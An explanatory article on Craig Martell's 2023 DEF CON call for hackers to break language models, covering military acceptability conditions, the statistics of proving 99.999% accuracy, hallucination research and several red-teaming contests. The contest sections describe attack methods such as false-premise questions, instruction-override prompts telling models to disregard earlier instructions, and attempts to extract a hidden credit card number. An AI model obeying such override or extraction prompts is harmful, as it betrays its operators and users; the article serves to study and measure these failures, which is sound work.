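# Craig Martell's 2023 DEF CON call to define when language models are reliable enough for military use

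## What Martell said at DEF CON, and his argument

On 11 August 2023 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, asked an audience of hackers in Las Vegas to break large language models and tell him how they did it. A large language model (LLM) learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it produce text. ChatGPT, released nine months earlier, was the best known. LLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false statements as plausible fact. Martell wanted the military to write down an acceptability condition for each use of an LLM, meaning the level of performance the model must meet before anyone uses it for that task.

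Martell was a tenured professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, specializing in natural language processing. According to his biography in DEF CON's talk listing, *Shall we play a game?*, he had also led AI teams at LinkedIn and Dropbox and headed machine learning at Lyft. The Defense Department hired him in April 2022 as the first head of its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). Joint Base San Antonio described his task as accelerating the adoption of data, analytics and AI. He left in April 2024. Cohesity (2024), a data security company, made him chief technology officer the next month, and Lockheed Martin (2025) appointed him to the same post in June 2025.

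DEF CON is a yearly hacker convention that in 2023 included a contest awarding points for making chatbots misbehave (Connecticut Public, 2023). The Pentagon launched its own generative AI group, Task Force Lima, the day before Martell spoke. His talk's title, "Shall we play a game?", is a line from the 1983 film *WarGames*. In the film, as the Defense Digital Service's *DDS x AI Village for DEF CON 31* retells it, only a hacker's success prevents a nuclear war. The abstract opens with a real scare from 1979, when NORAD, the North American air defence command, mistook a simulation for a full Soviet attack. It then describes the habit of equating AI with LLMs as "a dangerous detour".

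### The argument

Martell began by explaining that an LLM predicts the next word from the words before it and produces longer text by repeating that step. WeLiveSecurity (2023) gives his example from translation, in which perhaps five words could come next, given the earlier sentences, and the model picks the most likely one. Computer code has a strict format, so the model's output there is likely to be more accurate than in ordinary conversation. Martell held that even complex-sounding output comes from one big statistical model and involves no reasoning. He traced hallucination to the same source, since developers had built the models to produce fluent text, which is not necessarily true.

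As an example, Martell said he had asked ChatGPT who Craig Martell was, and it answered that Craig Martell was the character Stephen Baldwin played in *The Usual Suspects*. Baldwin did appear in the film, but his character was named McManus. A reader who knew neither Martell nor the film would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

Martell also thought that humans are "duped by fluency". "We evolved to treat things that speak fluently as reasoning beings," he said, according to VentureBeat's report of the talk. This matters more when people ask an LLM about subjects they don't know, because they are badly placed to notice its mistakes. Martell pointed out that such questions are much of an LLM's appeal. He asked the audience how easy it would be to sort the hallucinations from the facts in 30 paragraphs of generated text, and said that deciding whether the model has got something wrong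 imposes "a high cognitive load".

"I need hackers everywhere to tell us how this stuff breaks," Martell said. He argued that nobody could clearly define the acceptability conditions without knowing this, and that the Pentagon needed those conditions to push industry to build the right thing. The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military* adds that he had in mind something like the acceptance conditions that exist for autonomous driving. He wanted a model to be 99.999% correct when a soldier asks it how to connect a piece of equipment.

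### The claim that LLMs do not reason

This part of the talk is now the most out of date. In November 2026 a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running a non-public Anthropic model, found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture (*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, 2026), which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d that take n yes-or-no variables and return a number between 0 and 1. If the value of such a polynomial varies by some constant amount over its inputs, at least one variable must have an influence on it of at least 1/poly(d), a bound that depends on the degree and not on the number of variables. It follows that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can have at most a polynomial advantage over an ordinary one in how much of the input it needs to read.

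That result was one of several. Later the same month Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, listed AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. He also described OpenAI's proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This exponent describes how quickly the number of operations needed to multiply two large matrices grows with their size. The proof bears on Martell's claim because Aaronson had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that the exponent was 2. A system that could only return the likeliest continuation of what experts had already written would presumably have returned 2 as well.

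Martell's description of the mechanism may still be accurate as far as it goes. An LLM generates text piece by piece, predicting each piece from what came before. But Martell was wrong to infer from this what the model could not do, because a system may have to work out a correct proof in order to predict its next lines. If "reasoning" is defined so that nothing an LLM does qualifies, the word no longer helps anyone predict which tasks the model will fail at, which is what Martell needed it for.

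Martell has not withdrawn the claim. At an aerospace conference in January 2026 he defined AI as statistics at scale and added, "There is no thinking, there is no cognition, there is no magic", according to Aerospace America's *In the race against China, U.S. AI leadership depends on high-quality data*. He made a more defensible version of the claim on a panel in September 2025, in a transcript Nina Schick published in *AI is not Magical Pixie Dust*. He said that statistical methods are "guaranteed to be sometimes wrong", either because somebody gathered the wrong data or because the world changed after somebody gathered the right data. His example was a model that has learned to tell roads from cattle paths but may no longer detect a road after a bombardment leaves large craters in it. He had made the same point to Congress in 2024, when he said that operational AI would need continual testing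 and retraining as scenarios changed, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024).

The new proofs don't address that worry, because a war, unlike mathematics, changes between the time a model finishes training and the time someone uses it.

Martell's conclusion holds even if language models do reason, because it depends only on what he said about their fluency and the difficulty of checking their answers. A model could reason better than any human being and still give one dangerously wrong answer in a thousand, in the same assured prose as the rest. A user who reads assured prose as a sign of competence, and who lacks the knowledge to spot the bad answer, will act on it. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand whether that error rate is tolerable for the task, and then measure whether the model achieves it. A better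 model may even make the user's position worse in one respect, since few people would keep checking after several hundred good answers.

### Fluency, checking and the exchange with Gaetz

Martell's argument therefore depends on two claims about people, and he gave little support for them. For the claim that fluency dupes us, he appealed to evolution and told the story about *The Usual Suspects*. Reports of the talk in VentureBeat, The Decoder and WeLiveSecurity mention no experiment measuring how often users miss an LLM's errors. Both claims are plausible, and others who worked on the problem shared them. In Breaking Defense's *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’* (2024), Bill Streilein, the CDAO's chief technology officer, called LLMs dangerous because they "provide the very human-like interface to AI". This is an informed opinion, but it doesn't include a rate at which users miss errors.

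The claim about checking rests on more than anecdote, because part of it follows from hallucinations being unmarked. A reader looking for errors in 30 paragraphs has to check all 30, whether they contain ten errors or one. As models improve, a full check therefore takes the same work but finds fewer errors. According to WeLiveSecurity, Martell described people who do not check as lazy, but his own account of the work involved suggests a kinder explanation. A user who needs an answer in two minutes, and would need an hour to verify it, has a good reason to skip the check on most days.

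Representative Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, argued against Martell's view at a House subcommittee hearing on 22 March 2024. According to the official transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025), Gaetz asked about a report that ChatGPT, acting as an assistant to a military commander, had done well in scenarios from the video game *StarCraft II*. Martell replied that he saw the danger in the large demand for AI that would let novices replace experts, because the output is so hard to validate. Gaetz disagreed, saying, "I find a lot of novices showing capability as experts" once they have these models. Martell answered, "I think the reason is, it is extremely difficult to validate the output".

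Breaking Defense's account of the hearing leaves out Martell's words "I think the reason is", without which he merely repeats himself. With those words included, he seems to be explaining away Gaetz's observation by saying that novices look like experts because the people looking at their work cannot check it either. This is a fair criticism of Gaetz's evidence, which consisted of his own impressions. But the same reply could be made to almost any report of novices doing well, and it does not show that they do badly. Both men could be right if LLMs raise the average quality of novices' work but let through a few serious errors that an expert would have stopped. Experts could test this by grading work that novices did with and without a model, and counting the serious errors separately from the average mark. Neither man cited such a trial.

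Gaetz also suggested using one model to check another. He said he had used Claude, Anthropic's model, "to audit the hallucinations of ChatGPT and vice versa". How well this works depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model errs in 5% of its answers and the second misses a fifth of those errors. Then 1% of the answers are wrong and go undetected. If the two models were trained on much the same text and share most of their misconceptions, the second might miss four errors in five. Then 4% go undetected, and the audit has achieved little. Martell did not dispute the suggestion at the hearing. He had taken a harder line at DEF CON, if WeLiveSecurity reported him accurately, saying that a human had to do the validating and that nobody should use one or more models to validate another.

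That is slightly at odds with The Decoder's report of the same talk, in which he calls for reliable mechanisms to validate output automatically before use. The two are consistent if the automatic mechanism is not a second LLM.

### What he thought LLMs were good for

Martell told Gaetz that he was "totally onboard" with LLMs wherever people could easily check the output. He expected them to help most where they made experts, and others who knew their job well, better at their work. In SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, an interview after the DEF CON talk, he called himself sceptical of commercial LLMs because nothing constrained their output to be true. He still guessed that some uses were low-risk, such as first drafts, which a human will edit, and computer code, which somebody has to compile before it runs. He thought that looking up information might also work where the user can validate the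 facts.

The code example is weaker than he made it sound, because a compiler checks whether a program follows the rules of the programming language, not whether it computes the right thing.

A mathematical proof fits his test far better. Physical Superintelligence published its proof with a complete version in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks each step. A mathematician who cannot follow the argument can still rely on the result after confirming that the formal statement at the top matches the conjecture, which takes much less reading than the proof. Human referees do not give the same assurance. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls blogging in 2019 about an earlier attempt on the same problem that turned out to be wrong. So by Martell's own standard, the most impressive things LLMs had done by the end of 2026 are among the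 easy cases, because a machine can check a proof even if it was extremely hard to find. The answer to the soldier's question may be a single sentence from a manual, but a soldier who does not know the equipment can check it only by trying it on the equipment.

The same standard explains why he later praised a system that is often wrong. On the 2025 panel he described Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to interpret imagery, among other things. He said its determinations might be 60% correct, but it makes them much faster than a person would, and an expert soldier then corrects the rest. He accepted that level of accuracy when an expert checked the output, but he might not accept even a far more accurate system if a novice were using it.

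Martell's later statements change his emphasis more than his argument. HumanX, a conference organiser, reports that he now prefers the word "errors" to "hallucinations" because errors can be measured. In Expert Insights' podcast *What AI Really Is, And Isn't*, from his time at Cohesity, he favoured small, single-purpose models over the pursuit of general intelligence. In January 2026 he said that the Pentagon was "right in pushing hard for AI", but insisted that the people who use it remain responsible for its output.

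### From breaking models to setting conditions

The last step in the argument, that nobody can set acceptability conditions without first knowing how the models break, is slightly too strong. WeLiveSecurity's summary of the talk suggests that 20% hallucinations might be acceptable in a translation from English to German, but none would be in a life-and-death battlefield decision. Those limits depend on the consequences of an error, so one could set them without having seen a model fail. The hackers' knowledge would help in designing a good test. A tester who does not know where a model tends to fail may test it only on questions it usually answers correctly, and wrongly conclude that it will meet the condition in the field.

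Martell had asked for industry to be pushed, but two and a half years later he did not think it had happened. At the January 2026 conference, Marjorie Censer reported, he said that the AI industry had "punted the evaluation" of its products to the customer, and asked the audience to imagine a company delivering an F-35 fighter and leaving the buyer to find out whether it worked. His employer, Lockheed Martin, makes the F-35, so the comparison favoured his own company over other firms.

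## What an acceptability condition is, and what 99.999% accuracy would take

An acceptability condition sets the standard a customer should hold a language model to. Reports of Martell's talk include examples of these conditions but no general form for them. A usable condition specifies the use case, what counts as an error, the maximum error rate, a test that would show the model stays within that rate, and who checks the output before anyone acts on it. For a soldier with an unfamiliar radio, the condition might be that at most one in 100,000 answers on how to connect it may contain a step that would damage the radio or hurt somebody. Testers would have to show this with 95% confidence, using questions that soldiers really ask, and nobody would check an answer before the soldier followed it.

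What 99.999% accuracy would take depends on how the condition defines an error. Engineers often use "five nines" for availability, where it allows about five minutes and 16 seconds of downtime a year. Electronic Design's *The Limits of Testing in Safe Systems* points out that for a flight control system those minutes could be catastrophic if they came all at once, but might go unnoticed if they were spread over a million interruptions of 316 microseconds. Martell applied the term to correct answers, which raises a similar problem, because if 99.999% of individual steps are right, a 20-step procedure will still contain an error about once in 5,000 times. The condition should also limit how often the model may decline to answer, since a model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless.

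Benchmarks are fixed sets of test questions that let people compare models. A benchmark score is not an acceptability condition, because a high score may still be too low for a given task. A ban is not one either, because no test result would lift it.

"Justified confidence", a phrase Martell used in his interview with SecurityWeek, is closer to an acceptability condition. He said people in the military train with a technology until they know when it works and when it might not. He trusted his car's adaptive cruise control but didn't use its lane-keeping system, which he thought was terrible. People gain this kind of confidence by using a system, whereas they can write an acceptability condition before the system exists. Experience also justifies less confidence than people tend to think. By the arithmetic below, 1,000 uses of cruise control without a mishap show only that it works at least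 99.7% of the time. Martell came close to describing an acceptability condition when the interviewer asked about computer vision. He said the military had to "determine the precision we are willing to accept for the use case", build to that and test.

### Martell's examples

Some of the best-known examples come from reporters' summaries. Others come from Defense One's *The Pentagon just launched a generative AI task force*, an interview Martell gave when the Pentagon launched Task Force Lima.

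| Use | Errors tolerated | Who checks | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft of a document | No figure | The author, who edits it | Martell's |
| Summary of a lot of text for a legal document | No figure | The user, by some easy procedure | The reporter's example; the demand for a procedure is Martell's |
| Translation from English to German | Perhaps 20% | Not stated | A reporter's paraphrase |
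| Equipment instructions for a soldier | "Five nines" | Nobody, by implication | Martell's; the reporter added "99.999% accuracy" in brackets |
| Life-and-death battlefield decision | Perhaps none | Not stated | A reporter's paraphrase |
| "Anything kinetic", meaning lethal weapons | Use excluded | Does not arise | Martell's |

Only one of the numbers is certainly Martell's. For the first draft and the legal summary, he relied on a person checking the output rather than on an accuracy rate. He told Defense One that he would edit a draft carefully before passing it up the line "because my career is on the line".

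The 20% figure for translation, which WeLiveSecurity reported, is hard to use without knowing what it is a percentage of. A translation with one clumsy sentence in five would serve most purposes, but one that reverses the meaning of every fifth sentence is worse than no translation.

The battlefield figure of "zero hallucinations" has a different problem, because no amount of testing can show that an error rate is zero. Longer runs without errors can only show that the rate is lower. In practice the condition therefore works as a ban, which may be why Martell excluded weapons when he spoke to Defense One.

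### How many trials five nines would take

Suppose a model answers all n test questions correctly. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Engineers use the same rule for running time. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* (Bradshaw, 2013) states that to claim a given average time between failures, one needs three times that many hours without a failure.

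Showing that a model is 99% correct therefore takes about 300 trials without an error, and showing 99.999% takes about 300,000. If the testers allow for one failure, they need about 474,000. They have to choose between these plans beforehand. If they plan for 300,000 trials and extend the test to 474,000 only after seeing a failure, the chance of passing a model that just misses the standard rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

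The developer also needs a better model than the condition requires. A model with half the permitted error rate would complete 300,000 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate would do so about 74% of the time.

These numbers are small compared with those in the classic papers on software reliability. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy until its first expected failure would take more than a million years. The paper also describes an exception, a system that rarely receives inputs in service but that testers can run quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink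 to 16 days. A chatbot for soldiers resembles this exception, since each soldier may ask it only a few questions a day while testers can run thousands at once.

The difficulty is in marking the answers. Butler and Finelli warned that somebody must also determine whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it. At one minute per answer, 300,000 answers take 5,000 hours. An automatic marker would be faster, but if it missed half of the errors, a clean run of 300,000 would show 99.998% accuracy instead of 99.999%. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reached the same view of testing in general. They wrote that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so more of the remaining doubt concerned the test equipment and the means of judging the results.

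### Independence, representative questions and updates

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the questions the model will face in service. Both parts of that assumption are doubtful for language models. Suppose testers reach 300,000 questions by phrasing each of 3,000 facts in 100 ways. If the model gets each fact either right in every phrasing or wrong in every phrasing, they have in effect run only 3,000 trials, and a test with no errors shows only 99.9% accuracy.

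Representative questions are even harder to get. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, noted that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment. They knew of no way to predict it in one environment from tests in another. According to VentureBeat, Martell's soldier was setting up a new technology. Nobody has a record of what soldiers ask about equipment they have not yet received, and a tester at a desk will probably describe the cables more accurately than a tired soldier in the dark.

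Even a perfect test result applies only to the version tested. Littlewood and Strigini explained why earlier results can't simply be carried over to repaired software. The repair may introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system, and the only way they saw to gain confidence was to run the repaired software for a long time without a failure. They also calculated that an observer with no prior opinion, who has watched a system run without failure for some period, should give only even odds that it will run as long again. An update to a language model changes far more than a typical repair does, since it can alter the answer to any question, so testing has to start over after each update.

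For such reasons, some engineers reject numerical reliability targets for software altogether. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research sponsored by the British Ministry of Defence, concluded that numerical methods help to manage risk where they suit the software, but that standards are highly unlikely to require them because the methods don't suit all software.

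### Adding a human checker

Adding a human checker seems to be an easier way to reach 99.999% accuracy. If the model errs in 5% of its answers, the checker must catch 99.98% of the errors, missing no more than one in 5,000. That would be very hard, because people easily miss errors in fluent text. With a better model that errs once in 1,000 answers, the checker needs to catch only 99% of the errors. Testers could then try the model on 3,000 questions and the checker on 300 planted errors. If neither failed, they would have some evidence of 99.999% accuracy after 3,300 trials instead of 300,000, though with less than 95% confidence in both results together.

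This shortcut works only if the checker is as good at catching the model's real errors as at catching the planted ones. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar problem with safety systems that run several separately written programs and compare their outputs. The programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everybody. A model may likewise make most of its errors on obscure questions, where the checker is also weakest. Testers could avoid the problem by using only errors the model has made. But a model that errs once in 1,000 answers has to answer about 300,000 questions to produce 300 errors, so the shortcut would no longer save any work.

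### How often current models are wrong

Published error rates are far above the 0.001% that five nines would allow, although they measure something different. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gave the "hallucination rate" as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) defined this rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right, which also include partly correct answers and refusals. The rate measures how often a model guesses when it cannot answer correctly, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. At a rate of 59%, a model that gets half of the questions right is wrong on about 30% of them, and one that gets 90% right is wrong on about 6%.

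The difference can change which model looks better. In the original results, GPT-5 at its high setting answered 39% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it gave wrong answers to about 49% of all questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so it gave wrong answers to about 22%. Haiku would have been safer for a soldier who acts on every answer he is given.

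Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and gave the models no documents or search tools. A model given the equipment manual might do much better, so the benchmark doesn't show how far anyone is from meeting Martell's condition. It also couldn't show that a model had met the condition, because a perfect score on its 6,000 questions would establish only that the model's accuracy was at least 99.95%.

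The same measure illustrates how updates can change a model's results. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on 9 September that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Ten weeks later GPT-6.2 Astra was at 59%, though the two figures may come from slightly different versions of the test. Ten people each marking one answer a minute, 40 hours a week, would need more than twelve weeks to mark 300,000 answers, so they would still have been marking GPT-6 Astra's answers when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

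### Whether anyone can eliminate hallucination

Several researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable. One argument, from the theory of computation, shows that for some possible set of correct answers, any language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accepted this result but denied that it explains the failures people meet in practice. Infinitely many inputs can have a tiny total probability. For example, a model could fail on every question longer than a million characters without soldiers ever noticing. They proved that with enough good training data, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes. An acceptability condition concerns that probability, so the inevitability theorem doesn't rule out 99.999% accuracy. However,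 the proof doesn't show how to reach it with the data that exist.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) is more relevant to Martell's example. It distinguishes false memories of things in the training data from false generalizations to things outside it, and treats false generalizations as unavoidable for any system that has to generalize in an open world. New equipment is outside the training data, so a model asked about it has to generalize unless it can decline to answer.

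*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors are to be expected in a base model, which has only learned to imitate a body of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear just once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that and so reward guessing. OpenAI's summary of the work, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two models on a set of factual questions. One declined to answer 1% of them and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The other declined 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong.

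Kalai and colleagues proposed that tests state how confident a model must be before it answers. For a required confidence t, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points. At 90% the penalty is nine points, and at Martell's 99.999% it would be 99,999. They wrote that the penalty would ideally reflect the likely harm, but thought this impractical because harm varies with the application and its users. An acceptability condition is written for one application and one group of users, so it could specify the penalty.

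A model can make fewer errors by declining to answer when it is unsure, but it then withholds some correct answers too. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) estimated how many. They simulated a model that errs on 25% of questions and whose confidence matches its accuracy on average. Such a model may still be unable to tell which of its answers are wrong. To bring its errors down to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, it had to discard 52% of its correct ones. The loss was still about 28% with the best separation of right from wrong answers in the range they found typical of published work. Even an error rate of 5% is 5,000 times what Martell wanted. They suggest that models should express their doubts in the answer instead of withholding it. This would suit someone writing a first draft better than a soldier, who may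 have no way to resolve the doubt.

So a model that almost never hallucinates seems possible, but it is much less certain that such a model would answer enough questions to be worth using.

### Whether five nines asks too much

Human experts probably don't reach 99.999% accuracy either. Suppose a soldier can call a technician who is right 99% of the time. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make a tenth as many errors, yet Martell's condition would rule it out. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce risk, because surgeons fail fairly often. They added that military systems often have lower safety requirements than comparable civil ones, because protecting against an enemy takes sophistication, which conflicts with the simplicity that protects against faults.

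The best reply is that a model is more likely than a group of people to repeat the same error. Different technicians make different mistakes, but a model may give the same wrong answer to everyone who has the same radio and disable a whole unit's radios in one morning. A technician is also more likely to notice when he doesn't know enough to answer a question. These differences justify a stricter limit for the model than for the technician, although the developer can correct a shared error for everyone once somebody finds it.

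The reply does not justify 99.999% in particular, and Martell did not explain in the reported remarks why he chose that figure. One could derive a limit from the consequences. If soldiers ask a million such questions a year, 99.999% accuracy allows about ten dangerous answers, and a commander can judge whether that is too many.

Setting a limit that nobody can test is dangerous because regulators may end up accepting weaker evidence. Littlewood and Strigini complained that this happened in aviation, where certifiers required a very low probability of failure that nobody could demonstrate. One alternative they gave was to set a less strict requirement, at least early in a system's life, and openly treat this as a political decision about acceptable risk. For Martell's soldier, this might mean accepting 99.9% accuracy, which takes 3,000 trials without an error to demonstrate, and keeping the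 model away from any equipment that could explode.

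## What hackers can and cannot show about a model's reliability

Red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail in order to learn how it fails, can produce the list of failures that Martell wanted from hackers. But an acceptability condition limits how often the model may fail in ordinary use, and red-teaming doesn't measure that. A hacker who gets a chatbot to invent a law has proved that it can do so, but he may have needed thirty attempts, using prompts no ordinary user would write.

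To turn the list into an error rate, testers need to know what share of ordinary questions could provoke each kind of failure and how often the model fails on those questions. Multiplying the two gives that failure's contribution to the overall error rate. Suppose hackers discover that a model tends to accept false assumptions in a question. If 2% of soldiers' questions contain one, and the model goes along with 30% of these, then this failure alone makes 0.6% of its answers wrong, which is 600 times what five nines allows. Testers can measure the 30% by writing a few hundred such questions and marking the answers, but they need records of what soldiers ask to find the 2%.

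Rejecting a model takes far less testing than approving one. A model that was 99.999% correct would have only about a 1% chance of making any errors in 1,000 answers, so a single error would be strong evidence that the model falls short of that standard. Approving it would take about 300,000 answers without an error. But a single error is strong evidence only if the testers draw the 1,000 questions at random from those that users ask. Hackers choose questions they expect the model to get wrong, so their successes can refute a claim that a model never does something, but not a claim about how often it does.

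### The 2023 contest at DEF CON

DEF CON 2023, where Martell spoke, also hosted a contest to find faults in language models. Mislove's White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), called it the first public event of its kind. AI Village, a DEF CON group that works on machine learning and security, organised it with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. The eight models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Contestants had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops, according to Michigan Public's *What happens when thousands of hackers try to break AI chatbots* (2023). They chose from 21 challenges, such as making a model reveal a hidden credit card number, get a sum wrong or assert that a made-up landmark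 exists. When they believed they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation for grading.

The organisers' slides, titled *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 2,244 participants, 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which graders accepted 2,702. That is 42.3% of the submissions, although the slides give 45.39%. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports 15.5%, which is the same 2,702 successes divided by the number of conversations. Neither percentage is an error rate in Martell's sense, because all the participants were trying to cause errors. The 42.3% mostly reflects how often the graders agreed with contestants, who submitted only the conversations they thought had worked.

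The same problem affects the results for individual challenges. ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots’ weaknesses. Here’s what they found* reports success rates of 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography and 45% for false statements about the law, but only 20% for excusing human rights violations. The article concludes that chatbots are hard to trick into breaking their rules and easy to lead into inaccuracy. That may be right, but a wrong sum is also easier to recognise than an apology for forced labour, so contestants probably submitted fewer doubtful examples of wrong sums.

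The contest's results do not describe any particular model. Its final report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), explains that the data did not identify the vendors. Some had supplied research models with little safety training, and others complete systems with extra layers of protection.

Contestants tried 580 times to make a model misbehave by telling it to disregard its earlier instructions, and ITPro Today reports that they never succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that the trick's success rate on this mix of models was below about 0.5%. This is close to a usable measurement. An acceptability condition could set a maximum success rate for a known attack in the same way, though attackers would presumably switch to another.

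The finding most relevant to Martell's soldier was that contestants did best when they simply asked a question that assumed something false. The models often accepted the false claim and elaborated on it. The report warned that innocent users may do the same by accident, since people tell chatbots about their opinions and circumstances in a way they don't with search engines. A soldier who wrongly believes that his radio has a second antenna socket might ask what to plug into it and get an answer. A tester who writes questions from the manual would probably not think to include that mistake.

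Before the contest, *Prepare to Hack The Future* (2023), a primer for contestants apparently by the Defense Digital Service, already listed five broad categories of failure: wording that makes a model ignore its rules, help for attackers, harm to society, self-contradiction and false information. The hackers' contribution was to find out what triggers these failures.

### Turning findings into a test

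Humane Intelligence put the conversations on GitHub, and the contest's report suggests that vendors can use them as a benchmark. But the average conversation ran to more than nine messages, and a contestant's later messages responded to the model's last reply, so replaying them to a different model would often make no sense. Developers can also train their models on published questions, after which a good score means little. It would be better to use the contest only to identify kinds of failure, then write new questions about the task at hand, agree on the right answers beforehand, and keep the questions and answers secret.

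AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, written by one of the organisers, recommends limiting the number of turns in the easier challenges, which would help with the first problem. Contestants who can send only one message per attempt have to try a dozen different ideas instead of pressing the same one for a dozen turns. One-message failures are also easy to test on another model.

AI Village came closer to measuring reliability at the following year's convention. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this second contest as "less flashy and more procedural". Contestants attacked a single model, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, and were given its model card, which described the model's strengths and weaknesses. Some of the card's claims were statistical, such as that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about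 members of minority groups. To earn the highest bounties, contestants had to collect hundreds of samples showing that the model misbehaved more often than the card indicated.

A published rate that outsiders can try to refute is a large part of an acceptability condition, but the model card did not specify a use case. A CSET researcher won the prize for the best single submission with 20 requests for help with nonexistent legal documents, which the model tended to describe as if they were real. The organisers then added a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice. A buyer would want to know this, but the warning does not set a limit on errors. The prizewinner also doubted whether a 95% refusal rate in testing would hold in any particular use.

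### The Pentagon's bias bounty

The CDAO held its own exercise from 29 January to 27 February 2024, though it later said the exercise took place in the spring. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), the aim was to identify unknown risks in LLMs, starting with open-source chatbots. The companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran the exercise and used Pentagon money to pay for examples of bias.

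*Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the winner, who blogs as securingdev, is the fullest account of the contest. Contestants gave one open-source model imaginary but plausible military tasks and reported answers that favoured or disadvantaged people because of their sex, race, religion or another legally protected trait. The first 35 researchers to report five valid findings advanced to a second round, where the top three took most of the prize money. The winner submitted 150 findings. Among other things, the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that superior officers were men.

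He repeated his tests to show that his findings were no accident. In one, the model picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row. He calculated that the probability of this happening by chance was less than 0.06%, but if all ten possible trios were equally likely, it is one in a billion. This shows only that the model was consistent, and an unbiased model may also give the same answer every time to the same question. Changing one trait, such as a candidate's sex, while keeping the rest of the question the same would give better evidence of bias. He describes working towards such a method during the contest.

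His complaints may be more useful than his findings to someone writing an acceptability condition. He said the organisers started without an agreed way to classify bias. They rejected some of his reports because the model had hedged, for instance by calling women "likely" to be the ones caring for a family, and others because the client saw no bias in them. He had won, so he had less reason than most to exaggerate. The bounty showed that its organisers had not settled what would count as an error involving bias. ConductorAI changed some of the rules between rounds. If the CDAO had published a final version of the rules, it could have served as a definition of an error in later conditions.

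Martell said that the results "could powerfully impact future DoD AI policies and adoption", according to ExecutiveGov (2024), but HSToday reported only that the department "may consider" the outcome as a basis for research and policy recommendations. The CDAO had promised that a second bounty would soon follow, but when it looked back in January 2025, it mentioned only one bounty, which it called valuable without giving any results.

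### The military medicine pilot

That retrospective remark appeared in the announcement of the CDAO's next exercise, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. In autumn 2024, Humane Intelligence had over 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compare three popular LLMs on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They logged more than 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. The participants were volunteers from the military health system and used fictional patients, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare’* (2025). A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that some of the biases were demographic, but would not name the models.

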